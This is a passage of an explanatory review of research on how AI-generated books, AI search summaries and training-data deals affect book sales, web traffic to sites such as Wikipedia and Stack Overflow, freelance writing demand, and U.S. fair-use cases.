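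Some new authors publish at a rate that would be hard to reach without a language model. In the first version of the study, Reimers and Waldfogel found 36 authors who had started in 2024 or 2025 and already had at least 50 books in these eight subcategories. One had 456 books with 37 ratings in total, and the other 35 authors' books had no ratings.

Established authors have also been publishing more since 2024. Their output of books without AI text has stayed stable, according to Reimers and Waldfogel's later abstract, so the growth seems to come from books with AI text. This is good evidence that AI had not driven established authors out of the market by the end of 2025, but it doesn't show whether they were earning as much as before.

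### Whether AI books reduce other writers' earnings

Chakrabarty and colleagues also studied earnings in the paper where they measured rare expressions in bestsellers. They drew a random sample of self-published romances, thrillers and other genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out books whose Amazon sales rank had never been better than 1.5 million, since these sold almost nothing. For the remaining 14,419, they got the full text, ran it through Pangram chapter by chapter, and matched each book to daily sales figures supplied by a large publisher. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text.

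They divided the books by the share of passages that Pangram flagged, and compared sales from pre-orders and the first 90 days after release:

| Detected AI text | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

In the fiction study, books with no detected AI text earned about twice as much, on average, as books with more than 25% AI text. Reimers and Waldfogel's figures for 2025 imply a larger gap, with the average book without AI text having about eight times as many readers as the average AI book. The gap is probably smaller in the fiction study partly because it left out books that hardly sold, which would have removed many of the weakest AI titles.

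Books with more than 25% AI text made up almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 and about 20% in spring 2026. The most successful of these brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year, before Amazon's commission.

Most authors who tried AI did not publish faster afterward. Chakrabarty and colleagues tracked the output of 824 authors, and 311 published faster after their first book with substantial AI text. Among the 385 who released more such books, however, 287 published faster.

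The paper's main claim is that these books have caused market dilution, so the average book earns less. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of books selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell 54%.

Part of this fall results from the sample's start date, because it contains no books from before January 2023. Every book in it was less than three months old in the first quarter, while some were three years old by the 13th. If authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the total in the sample would have grown 13-fold. It grew 38.3-fold, so quarterly releases averaged about three times the first quarter's number.

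Revenue per selling book would also have fallen without AI, because most books sell best when they are new. Suppose the same number of novels come out each quarter, and each earns $100 in its first quarter and $10 in every later one. By the 13th quarter, 13 times as many books are selling as in the first, but revenue is only 2.2 times as high, so revenue per selling book has dropped by 83%.

Comparing books at the same age avoids this problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared what books released in 2023 and 2025 earned from pre-orders and their first 90 days on sale. Revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genre groups. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven, so the decline was not just the result of low-earning AI books lowering the average.

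This is much better evidence of dilution, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. Revenue per book rose in 2024 for books with and without AI text, even though AI books were spreading. Without data from before 2023, nobody can tell whether earnings were already declining. The authors in each group may also have changed. If a successful novelist began using AI for a few passages, their books would move into the middle row of the table, and average earnings in the top row would fall even if everyone earned the same as before.

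Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a general slump can't explain their results, because revenue per book without AI text rose 35% in fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and spread least. This fits their explanation, but fantasy may simply have become more popular.

They also found that books without AI text held about 88% of a genre's top 25 places when AI books were rarest and 63% when they were most common. Some of that drop would happen even if the 25 books were picked at random, because a larger share of the available books contained AI text.

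Books without AI text had a larger share of sales than AI books across genres, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with more titles in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library. This may be because subscribers are more willing to try an unknown author when another book costs them nothing extra. The sales figures don't separate loans from purchases, so they can't be used to test this explanation directly.

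Reimers and Waldfogel found that use of the average book without AI text stayed about the same through 2025, which seems to count against dilution. But they looked at projected use over six years for all kinds of books, while the fiction study looked at revenue in the first three months. Established authors were also releasing more books, and an author who publishes three books instead of two and earns a third less from each makes the same amount overall.

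Their demand model also implies some dilution. With σ at 0.443, about 43% of the use that AI books received in 2025 would otherwise have gone to that year's other new books, a loss of about 5% for those other books. Because σ is assumed, this result doesn't confirm that dilution happened, but it gives a rough idea of how large the effect might be. A convincing test would follow the same writers from well before 2023, in genres that AI reached at different times.

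### How far to trust the AI detector

Both studies rely on Pangram, so they could share its errors. In Pangram's own tests, the version used for the fiction study wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data, Pangram found almost no AI text in books from 2020–2022, which provides an outside check on false alarms. Reimers and Waldfogel also calculated what share of books would contain AI text if AI accounted for all the growth in releases since 2022, and the result was close to the share Pangram detected.

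Even a tiny error rate can matter in a long book, because the fiction study moved a book out of the group with no AI text if a single passage was flagged. If entirely human novels had 200 passages each, and each passage had an independent 0.04% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 8% of those novels would be misplaced. It would take 51 false alarms to put such a novel in the group with more than 25% AI text, which is practically impossible unless something in the author's style repeatedly triggers them.

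AI text that the detector misses is a more serious concern. In the experiment with trained writers, Pangram caught hardly any of the fine-tuned model's passages. If skilled producers use similar methods, both studies count their books as human. Those may be the best AI books on sale, so the studies could overstate how badly AI books sell and understate how many readers AI books take from human writers. The previews add to this problem because a book may have a human opening and AI chapters later.

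A detector also can't measure how much a person contributed. The fiction study counted as AI every passage that Pangram did not label "Human Written", which could include human drafts that AI had polished. The choice of 25% as the dividing line matters less, because the pattern is much the same at 50%, where AI books made up 15.0% of titles and 7.1% of revenue.

### Readers' suspicions about specialist books

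Neither study shows how specialist nonfiction in particular sells. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) offers some evidence of how its readers react to suspected AI writing. Dibia collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories, and used GPT-5.2 to identify reviewers who suspected that AI had written the book. It identified 38 such reviews (4.4%). The share was 35% for books about generative AI, 5.7% for gardening, 5.4% for computer security and 0.8% for American history.

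Some reviewers who accused books of being written by AI had good evidence. One wrote that a herb guide contained photographs of the wrong plants and that its author didn't exist. Others were guessing, including two who accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT was available. Dibia sorted the 36 accusations that were clear enough to classify and found that seven gave no evidence and 15 relied mainly on prose style or a lack of depth, though people can write shallow, formulaic books too.

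Readers may suspect human experts of using AI because of the subject they write about. Among reviewers who complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was in one of the three AI categories, compared with 4.4% when it was in gardening, history or self-help. Some of the extra suspicion could be justified, because the AI categories may contain more AI-written books.

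Technical books on other subjects may face the same problem. Among books published since 2023, 7.2% of critical reviews of computer security and programming books mentioned AI authorship, compared with 2.9% for the non-technical categories. The 7.2% figure comes from only 97 reviews of 11 books.

The accusations had no visible effect on how bestsellers ranked. Books with at least one accusation had a median position of 5.5 in their category, compared with 7.0 for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. One self-published guide to making money with ChatGPT averaged 4.1 stars, although nine of its 18 critical reviews in the sample came from readers who suspected AI. But every book in the study was already a bestseller, so Dibia could not have seen whether suspicion kept other books off the lists.

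### An image market where AI took over the niches

Stock photography provides clearer evidence that AI can displace human work, especially in small markets. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large website where businesses, bloggers and journalists buy images. In December 2022, the site announced that it would accept AI images if artists labelled them. It excluded them from editorial images of real brands for legal reasons, so the researchers could use searches for brand names such as Starbucks as a comparison group.

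Goldberg and Lam treated each of 1,841 search terms, such as "tennis ball", as a separate small market. They then compared the change in ordinary markets with the change in brand markets over the same period. For example, if sales grew by 20% in ordinary markets and 5% in brand markets, they would attribute about 15 percentage points to AI. This comparison gives them a stronger basis for claims about cause than either book study has.

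After AI images went on sale, the number of new images each month rose by about 119%, while the number made without AI fell by about 20%. The researchers' estimates also imply that AI images increased total sales by nearly half but reduced sales of images made without AI by about a third.

The effect was strongest in small markets, where Goldberg and Lam report that production was "tipping almost completely" to AI. Sales also grew by a larger percentage there. Buyers with unusual requests seem to have had more to choose from, though human artists supplied less of it.

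The market for niche writing might develop differently. The website charged the same price for every image, so human artists could not undercut AI or charge more for better work, whereas authors can do both. Buyers can also see a whole image before paying and judge whether it suits them, but someone who buys a book about an unfamiliar subject may never find out that it is wrong.

Stock images also rarely need to be true. An article about road rage can use a picture of an angry driver who doesn't exist, but an invented explanation for a footbridge is worse than none. The closest equivalent to Vigen's account would be an editorial photograph of something real. The website kept AI images out of the market for editorial photographs, so the study can't show how they would have competed there.

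Human work may last longer where a real person matters. Artists selling realistic images of people need signed permission from anyone recognisable. In markets that mainly sold images of people, production without AI fell by about 17%, compared with 23% elsewhere, even though total production grew more there. Goldberg and Lam suggest that the permissions help human artists to set their work apart. But this advantage is legal, and a historian who interviews a former pupil doesn't automatically have a similar one.

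Some niche text resembles a stock image. A short description of a minor tourist sight may need only to be pleasant and roughly right, and many buyers won't care who wrote it. Travel was the fastest-growing book category on Amazon and had the highest share of AI text, so this kind of writing may already be moving in the same direction as stock images.

### Why readers can prefer AI extracts but buy fewer AI books

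In the experiment with trained writers, general readers judging quality chose passages by ordinary prompted models 57% of the time. Yet in the fiction study, books with substantial AI text earned about half as much per title as books without any. Both findings can be right, because a book's sales depend on much more than how readers judge a single passage.

One difference between the experiment and Amazon is who the authors are. In the experiment, both sides worked from the same outline, so the ideas behind the AI and human passages were equally good. On Amazon, AI books come disproportionately from newcomers and from authors whose earlier books were unpopular. The same-author comparison suggests that this difference in authors accounts for more than half of the gap in use between AI and human books.

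The experiment also guaranteed that somebody read every passage. On Amazon, a new ebook competes with some 300,000 others released in the same month, so it may go unread however well it is written. An established novelist already has readers waiting for the next book.

Book length may also matter, since a model that writes 450 good words may fail to keep a plot coherent over 80,000. A reader who enjoys one AI romance may not want a tenth that is much like it.

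Detection errors could explain some of the gap, because revenue from any books by fine-tuned models would mostly be counted as revenue from human-written books. Readers' dislike of AI labels probably explains little of it, since none of the novels had one.

AI books can be a good business even when each title sells poorly. Someone who produces ten novels in the time it used to take to write one, and earns half as much from each, makes five times as much in total.

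The difficulty of getting noticed protects established novelists somewhat, but it may protect people who write about niche subjects less. A reader choosing among thousands of thrillers can pick a familiar author, but one looking for a book about the footbridges of Minnesota may find only one, and will probably buy it whether or not a person wrote it.

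## What happens to the sites that models learn from

Someone who wants a book about Minnesota's footbridges has to buy one, but a reader who would settle for a web page may no longer have to visit it, because a chatbot or search engine can give them the answer from the page. The site's owner then gets nothing from that reader and may eventually write less.

### From a lost visit to a lost page

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone who searched in the United States. An Overview is an answer that a model writes from several web pages, usually placed above the ordinary links. A reader who is satisfied with it doesn't click through to those pages. An ad-funded site loses a few cents, and a site that depends on subscriptions or donations loses a chance to ask for them. Both also lose anything the reader might have added, such as a correction.

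Wikipedia depends on this last step more than most sites because its readers write it. Nearly 90% of its visitors have historically come through Google, according to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs it. Wikipedia has about 1.5 billion readers a month, 7.7 million donors a year and 273,000 editors, according to the Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27. If 8% of readers left, and they were as likely to be editors as those who stayed, Wikipedia would lose about 22,000 editors.

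The visitors Wikipedia loses to AI summaries probably aren't typical. Many people look up one fact and leave, and a summary can replace those visits most easily. Someone who reads a whole article and notices a mistake is more likely to become an editor, and may still visit. But the Wikimedia Foundation has warned that with fewer visits, "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content", as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports.

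The public record gets worse only if people stop writing new pages or maintaining old ones. Losing readers doesn't damage it by itself. If a thousand people read about a footbridge in an Overview, the page it came from is still there. The economic models of knowledge collapse assume that people do stop contributing, but traffic figures can't show whether this happens.

### What AI summaries do to clicks

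The best evidence on reading comes from a randomised experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. A second group saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

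When Google produced an Overview, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks to outside pages per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose browser extension hid it. The Overview therefore cut clicks by 38%, or 39.8% according to a later revision. On searches that produced no Overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference. Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches, so clicks across all searches fell by roughly 15%.

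The whole effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, and the highest-ranked links lost the most clicks. Links inside Overviews offset little of the loss, receiving only about 8% of all clicks, according to Agarwal and Sen. People in the two groups spent about the same time on the pages they opened, which does not support Google's argument that the visits it still sends are better. People who saw Overviews also did not report a better search experience, though a survey after two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search.

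Earlier figures show a similar pattern. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked almost 70,000 searches by 900 American adults. They clicked an ordinary link on 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Pew compared different searches, so people might have clicked less on the ones with summaries even if no summary had appeared. The experiment suggests that this explains little of the gap. When Overviews were hidden, searches that would have triggered one led to nearly as many clicks as the rest (0.61 against 0.66).

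### How much reading Wikipedia has lost

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated what Overviews did to a single large site. They compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with the German versions of the same articles, because Google didn't show Overviews by default in Germany during 2024. Search visits to the average English article fell from 4,222 a month before the American launch to 3,559 after it. The German average fell from 624 to 557. The effect is the ratio of the two changes:

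(3,559 / 4,222) ÷ (557 / 624) ≈ 0.945

English articles lost about 5.5% of their visits relative to German ones, and 4.8% in a similar comparison with French. Together the estimates imply about 100 million fewer search visits a month. But total visits fell by 16% for English articles and 11% for German ones, so a decline about two-thirds as large occurred where Overviews were not yet the default.

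Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole effect, their search visits would have fallen by about 13%. That is close to the 15% implied by the experiment, though the two figures come from different years and cover different sites.

The size of the effect is uncertain. A comparison with Japanese articles gives a fall of 16.5%. The German and French results also assume that the languages did not drift apart for other reasons, and they are no longer statistically secure if that drift could have reached about 40% of the largest monthly change seen before the launch. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the measure of referrals altogether.

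The better-known figure comes from the Wikimedia Foundation, which announced in October 2025 that human page views on Wikipedia between March and August were 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. The Foundation had first corrected its counts because an apparent surge of readers from Brazil turned out to be bots disguised as people. The figure is a before-and-after comparison, so it includes every reason people might have had for visiting less.

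Some of those reasons are older than ChatGPT. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), by a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, reports that page views across Wikimedia's sites fell by 9% between 2016 and 2025 while the number of internet users nearly doubled. Henner blames a generation that scrolls instead of searching, and calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire".

The pattern across languages gives him some support. Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, sampled 5,000 articles on important subjects and compared their views in the year to March 2026 with those in 2016–2019. Across eight languages, views fell 26%. English had the smallest drop, 15%, although English speakers have had the best models for longest. If chatbots were the main cause everywhere, English should have had one of the largest drops.

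The Wikimedia Foundation now treats the loss of search traffic as permanent. One of its goals is to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December, according to The Signpost (2026), the Wikipedia volunteers' newspaper.

### Whether people have stopped contributing

The clearest case of lost writing is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises research by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, who found that activity on the site fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release.

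The estimate depends on comparing Stack Overflow with sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. An early version of the paper, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), lists the Russian-language Stack Overflow, its Chinese equivalent Segmentfault, and two sites for university and research mathematics. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, and ChatGPT was initially poor at advanced mathematics. Some people in Russia and China used it anyway, which would make the estimate too low. Any other problem that affected only Stack Overflow would be counted as an effect of ChatGPT, which would make the estimate too high.

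Records of individual browsing help with the second problem. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) followed 2,041 American households that began using chatbots at different times in 2022 and 2023, and compared those that had started with those that hadn't yet. After starting, people visited Stack Overflow much less. A general decline of the site is unlikely to explain the difference, since it would have affected both groups. However, only 287 of the households used Stack Overflow often enough to count, and a drop in visits doesn't necessarily mean a drop in posts.

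Chatbot users did not cut their visits to Wikipedia or Reddit, a site of thousands of discussion communities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared posting in 26 communities where people ask for practical advice, such as legal or technical help, with posting in 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants. Most posts in the hobby communities aren't questions a model could answer. Between the winter and spring before ChatGPT's release and the same six months after it, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities.

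They also checked whether AI-written posts had replaced human ones. Using AI detectors, they estimated that the share of AI-written posts grew 2–3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. That gap would have had to be 5.1 points to hide even the smallest decline that earlier researchers had reported for Reddit. They found no extra AI text in the comments people received.

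Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect must have been zero. They often found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community were already growing and shrinking at different rates. Communities for idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, had been losing about 18% of their posts a year before ChatGPT's launch. They lost 18% after it too, so the later decline need not mean that people were using ChatGPT instead.

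This is a serious reason for caution about every study of this kind, including those of Stack Overflow. It doesn't show that Stack Overflow's losses were drift, since the placebo dates came from Reddit. Ibrahim and Zaki also estimate that their own design could reliably detect only a decline of about 14% or more. They can rule out a decline of more than 3.4% because their estimate happened to be positive. Their main comparison ends in May 2023, when many people had not yet tried a chatbot.

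More recent evidence from Reddit is also reassuring. Research that Ibrahim and Zaki cite found that Google's Overviews raised the number of comments in affected communities by 12% but did not clearly change the number of posts. Overviews link to Reddit unusually often, so summaries can bring a site new contributors if they send it enough visitors.

The evidence from Wikipedia is less clear. By Henner's figures, new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37%. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started the decline in registrations. Henner worries that with fewer newcomers, each veteran who leaves will be harder to replace, and a fall in readers now would make that worse only after some years.

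### Small sites and obscure questions

In the browsing records, Padilla and colleagues found that chatbot users made over 20% fewer searches, though the drop took about 20 weeks to appear. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they then ranked websites by traffic and divided the total into four equal parts. Seven websites made up the top quarter, and about 4.5 million made up the bottom one. Chatbot users' traffic to the 500 largest sites did not decline significantly, but their traffic to the bottom quarter fell by 41.8%.

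A small site would lose 41.8% of its visitors only if all of them took up chatbots. If a tenth did, it would lose about 4%. The researchers counted browser requests, including some that pages make in the background, so the figure isn't a direct count of people reading. Still, it makes sense that small sites would be affected most, because people type the names of large sites from habit but usually reach small ones through search.

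However, small sites aren't necessarily about niche subjects. Many of the 4.5 million probably offer homework help or recipes, which models handle well. On Stack Overflow, where posts can be sorted by subject, they fell most for the most widely used programming languages. New users were more likely to leave than experienced ones, and the questions people still asked were harder and more complex.

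That pattern fits the tests in which models knew well-documented subjects best. It also means that Stack Overflow lost writing on subjects that were already well documented, where the loss does the least harm to the written record.

Villa's figures for Wikipedia suggest something similar. In all eight languages, articles on mathematics, physical science and technology lost the most readers, with falls of 43% to 85%, while in half the languages biography and geography lost less than 10%. Villa doesn't explain the difference, but it may be that a textbook explanation of a theorem is easy to replace, while people looking up a person or a town want details and recent changes. Among English articles, the tenth that editors had updated most recently lost about 7% of their views, while the tenth that had gone longest without an update lost 34%. This may be partly because editors prefer to update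 articles that people read. Villa chose only subjects that Wikipedia's editors consider important, so none of these articles is as obscure as one about a suburban footbridge.

Obscure subjects may already have lost some of their protection. Most of the Stack Overflow and browsing data come from a time when chatbots answered from memory and gave no links. An AI Overview can summarize a page just as easily when it is the only account of a subject, and a plausible answer can keep readers from visiting the site even if the answer is bad.

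Nobody seems to have measured this directly. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan left out any article with fewer than ten search visits in any month before the launch, in either language, and their method gives popular articles the most weight. Their data are public, so someone could at least compare the less visited half of the sample with the more visited half. Agarwal and Sen could run a better test by sorting their participants' searches by how many independent pages could answer them.

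### What a site's owner can do

How much money a site funded by advertising loses depends on its size. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that advertising earns roughly $9 to $31 per thousand page views. A specialist site that lost 15% of its 20,000 monthly search visits would earn $27 to $92 less a month. That might matter little to a hobbyist, who may mind losing the readers more. Larger businesses have lost much more. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff. The Planet D, a travel blog, lost half its traffic in 2024, soon after Overviews launched. Neither case has a comparison group.

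Blocking AI companies' crawlers doesn't seem to bring readers back. News publishers that blocked them saw visits fall by about 23% relative to publishers that hadn't yet done so, PPC Land reports. The publishers that blocked first may already have been in trouble, so blocking may not have caused the fall. In June 2026, Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers keep their work out of its AI search features without leaving search. Agarwal and Sen point out that this may not help much, because an AI Overview written from other sites will still appear above the publisher's link.

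The only site on a subject has an advantage over a newspaper. If it withholds its page from a model, the model has no other account to summarise, and a reader who wants the answer has to visit the site. The advantage lasts until somebody else retells the story, which happened in less than a week with Vigen's footbridge.

### Wikipedia's rule against model-written articles

Sites that people write together must also decide whether to let models do the writing. AI-generated text has spread quickly across the web, but in March 2026 English Wikipedia adopted a rule against model-written text in its articles.

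The community already had strong feelings about AI writing. When The Signpost printed Henner's essay in January, an editor added a note that Henner had used Claude to help write and copyedit it, and advised readers who found this offensive to avoid the essay. Yet The Signpost later published Villa's analysis, for which he had used an AI coding tool to collect and process the page views. A rule about article text concerns only the use of a model to write prose, not to gather numbers.

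The practical reason for such a rule is to save volunteers' time. A model can write a long article with dozens of references in minutes, but a person may need hours to check whether the references support it. A site that is recruiting fewer newcomers can't easily spare those hours.

A rule against AI text is hard to enforce because readers and detectors both miss some of it and may also flag an editor who writes stiff, regular prose. Volunteers can still check whether the sources exist and support the article's claims. That takes a few searches on a well-covered subject, but if an article about a 1950s footbridge cites a highway report available only on paper, somebody would have to go to the archive.

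## What clients, AI companies and courts pay for human text

Volunteers who check Wikipedia articles against archives work for free, but a client would have to pay a freelance writer to do the same research. Online job marketplaces' records of freelance jobs show how demand for paid writing has changed since ChatGPT was released. AI companies also pay for some of the text their models use, and courts are deciding how much they can use without paying.

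### Freelance writing after ChatGPT

Demirci and colleagues used job posts from a large freelancing platform to compare demand for writing and coding, which ChatGPT can partly do, with demand for work that relies more on manual effort. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for manual work, according to *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers. Posts for writing alone fell by 30% on the same relative measure, according to the research review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Because that figure is relative, posts for writing would have fallen by only 23% if posts for manual work had risen by 10% over the same months.

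According to the same review, Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in writing-related occupations exposed to ChatGPT got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less, which implies about 3% less per job. These losses are much smaller than the fall in posts, perhaps because a post advertises new work, while freelancers can also earn money from existing clients. Both results describe the early months, when ChatGPT was far weaker than it is now.

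The newest figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by staff of OpenAI and the freelancing platform Upwork. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, job posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall. Over the following year, their share of all posts fell by 0.57 percentage points, or almost a third, to 1.27%. Even among posts that involved AI, the share asking for AI-generated written content fell between 2023 and 2025, so running a model for clients doesn't look like a growing trade for writers.

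Content writing made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations in the report's sample, and Chin and colleagues suggest that clients now draft blog posts and product descriptions themselves. That is plausible, but the report has no comparison group, and they present the results as descriptive. Their employers also have an interest in the findings, since one sells the AI and the other takes a cut of freelancers' earnings.

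Experienced, top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations did no better than others and may have done worse, according to research summarised in *From Producing to Validating* (2026), so the evidence doesn't clearly show that the best writers lose least. One possible reason is that ChatGPT narrows the gap between writers. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, it cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. A client who can get good prose from a cheaper writer has less reason to pay extra for an experienced, highly rated one.

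However, a high rating mostly shows that a writer delivers clear work on time. It is weak evidence that the writer knows anything that isn't already in print. Other studies sort the work differently. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Teutloff and colleagues found demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs. In work that AI complements, such as programming machine-learning systems, skilled freelancers gained and novices lost. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) projects that, in Kenyan freelancers' writing work, proofreading and research are more exposed than tasks that depend on context or on dealing with people. This forecast is based on the features of each task, not on what freelancers earned.

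Demand for expertise may also have grown on Upwork. While content writing shrank, corporate and contract law's share of all posts rose by 0.49 percentage points, and immigration law's rose by 0.41. Lawyers write a lot, but their clients may be paying mainly for someone who understands their case and takes responsibility for mistakes. None of these comparisons sorts writing jobs by how much has already been written about the subject, so the price of niche writing remains unknown.

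### What AI companies pay for existing text

AI companies rarely publish what they pay for text, so most of the known prices come from press reports or from people who received an offer. In November 2024, HarperCollins offered some of its nonfiction authors $2,500 a book to let an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, train on their work for three years. HarperCollins would keep another $2,500. For an 80,000-word book, the full price is about 6 cents a word, half of it for the author. The trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment would charge about 25 cents a word for a new manuscript. The licence fee is useful extra income from an existing book, but it is too low to make a living from writing new ones.

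Forum posts are much cheaper. Google agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its content, Reuters reported in February 2024. Reddit had about 17 billion posts and comments at the time, so the price was roughly a third of a cent per item per year. The money went to Reddit, although its users had written the posts.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Amazon had agreed to pay *The New York Times* $20–25 million a year, about 1% of the newspaper's annual revenue. The agreement covers both AI training and the display of excerpts in Amazon's products, so it has no simple price per word.

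These buyers seem to want large volumes of text and a steady supply of new material. They don't seem to insist on exclusivity, since Reddit made a similar deal with OpenAI a few months after its deal with Google. Publishers can also charge for material that crawlers can't reach. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a court brief supporting OpenAI, points out that publishers can sell real-time, paywalled or proprietary content whether or not the law requires a licence for training.

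### Whether a small site can sell

A specialist site has little text to offer, and negotiating a contract for 40 pages can take as much work as negotiating one for 40,000. At HarperCollins's rate of 6 cents a word, Vigen's 6,000-word post about the footbridge would earn $360, which might not cover an hour of a lawyer's time.

Some newer schemes remove the need for negotiation. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began testing "pay per crawl" in July 2025. A site's owner sets a price for each request. A participating crawler that requests a page receives a "payment required" message stating the price, and gets the page only if its operator agrees to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site's owner. Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched two months later, also lets site owners request payment each time an AI answer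 uses their work. Both schemes depend on AI companies choosing to take part.

Even if they all did, a small site might earn very little. If a site has 100 pages, charges one cent per request, and five companies each fetch every page four times a year, the owner would receive $20 a year. A company could also store a page it had paid for once and use it to answer thousands of questions. Payment for each use would solve that problem. But like advertising, these schemes reward popular pages, and at one cent per use, a page that helps ten people a year would still earn only ten cents.

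A writer with the only page on a niche subject, such as one footbridge, could ask an AI company for more money. The company could decline, because it is unlikely to lose many subscribers if its chatbot can't answer questions about that subject.

### Paying experts to write something new

AI companies pay far more for some text written to order than for existing text. Mercor, which recruits professionals to help train models, said in October 2025 that it paid its contractors more than $85 an hour on average. These contractors write difficult questions, reference answers and the criteria for grading a model's work. At that rate, a specialist would take about 30 hours to earn the $2,500 that HarperCollins offered for a book.

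A published book is useful to a model mainly as one more example of good text, whereas an expert can be asked for the explanation or correction that the model lacks. The average probably covers large differences in pay between fields, and Mercor has an obvious reason to advertise high pay. Demand is also likely to depend on what the AI companies' customers need, so a tax lawyer or a cardiologist can expect more offers than someone who knows the history of suburban footbridges.

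### Fair use and market dilution

AI companies have less reason to buy licences if the law already lets them train on text for free. In the United States, they rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". The last factor is the part of the law that comes closest to addressing how cheap machine text affects the value of human writing.

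In June 2025, two federal judges in northern California disagreed, within two days, about whether copyright law protects authors from competition by model-written text. The first, William Alsup, heard *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors whose books Anthropic had copied. He ruled that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that this did not excuse downloading others from pirate libraries. The authors argued that models would produce a flood of competing books. According to Mass Law Blog, Alsup compared this argument to complaining that schools teach children to write well. He held that copyright law does not prevent this kind of competition.

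Vince Chhabria, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, called that comparison "inapt" because one person with a model can produce text on a commercial scale. Copyright cases about market harm usually concern a copy that people buy instead of the original. Chhabria argued that a model trained on books could also harm their market indirectly, by filling it with cheap competitors that copy none of the books' sentences. According to Publishers Weekly, he thought AI books might barely affect famous authors but could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed".

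This is the legal version of market dilution. If it is correct, AI companies would often have to pay for training. But Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had never mentioned dilution in their complaint and offered "no meaningful evidence" of it (order quoted by the lawyer Barry Sookman, 2025). Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of Amazon fiction has since supplied some such evidence, although it can't prove that AI caused the fall in earnings.

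An individual author would also find it very hard to show that copying their novel caused the harm, because a model trained without it would produce just as many competing novels. Courts can partly avoid this problem by asking what would happen to the market if the same conduct were widespread.

Judges also disagree about whether a lost licence fee counts as harm. In a 2025 case about a legal search tool, Judge Stephanos Bibas counted damage to a potential market for AI training data, according to Matthew Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025). Chhabria rejected that argument as circular, because authors lose a fee only if the law entitles them to one, which is what the court has to decide.

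### The case for free training

The U.S. Department of Justice sets out the main objections to Chhabria's theory. It argues that courts should judge training and output as separate uses. Training copies a whole book without showing any of it to the public, while the output that reaches the public usually reproduces little or nothing that copyright protects. Nobody can own a genre, so on this view new romances that share no protected wording with older ones are ordinary competition, however many there are.

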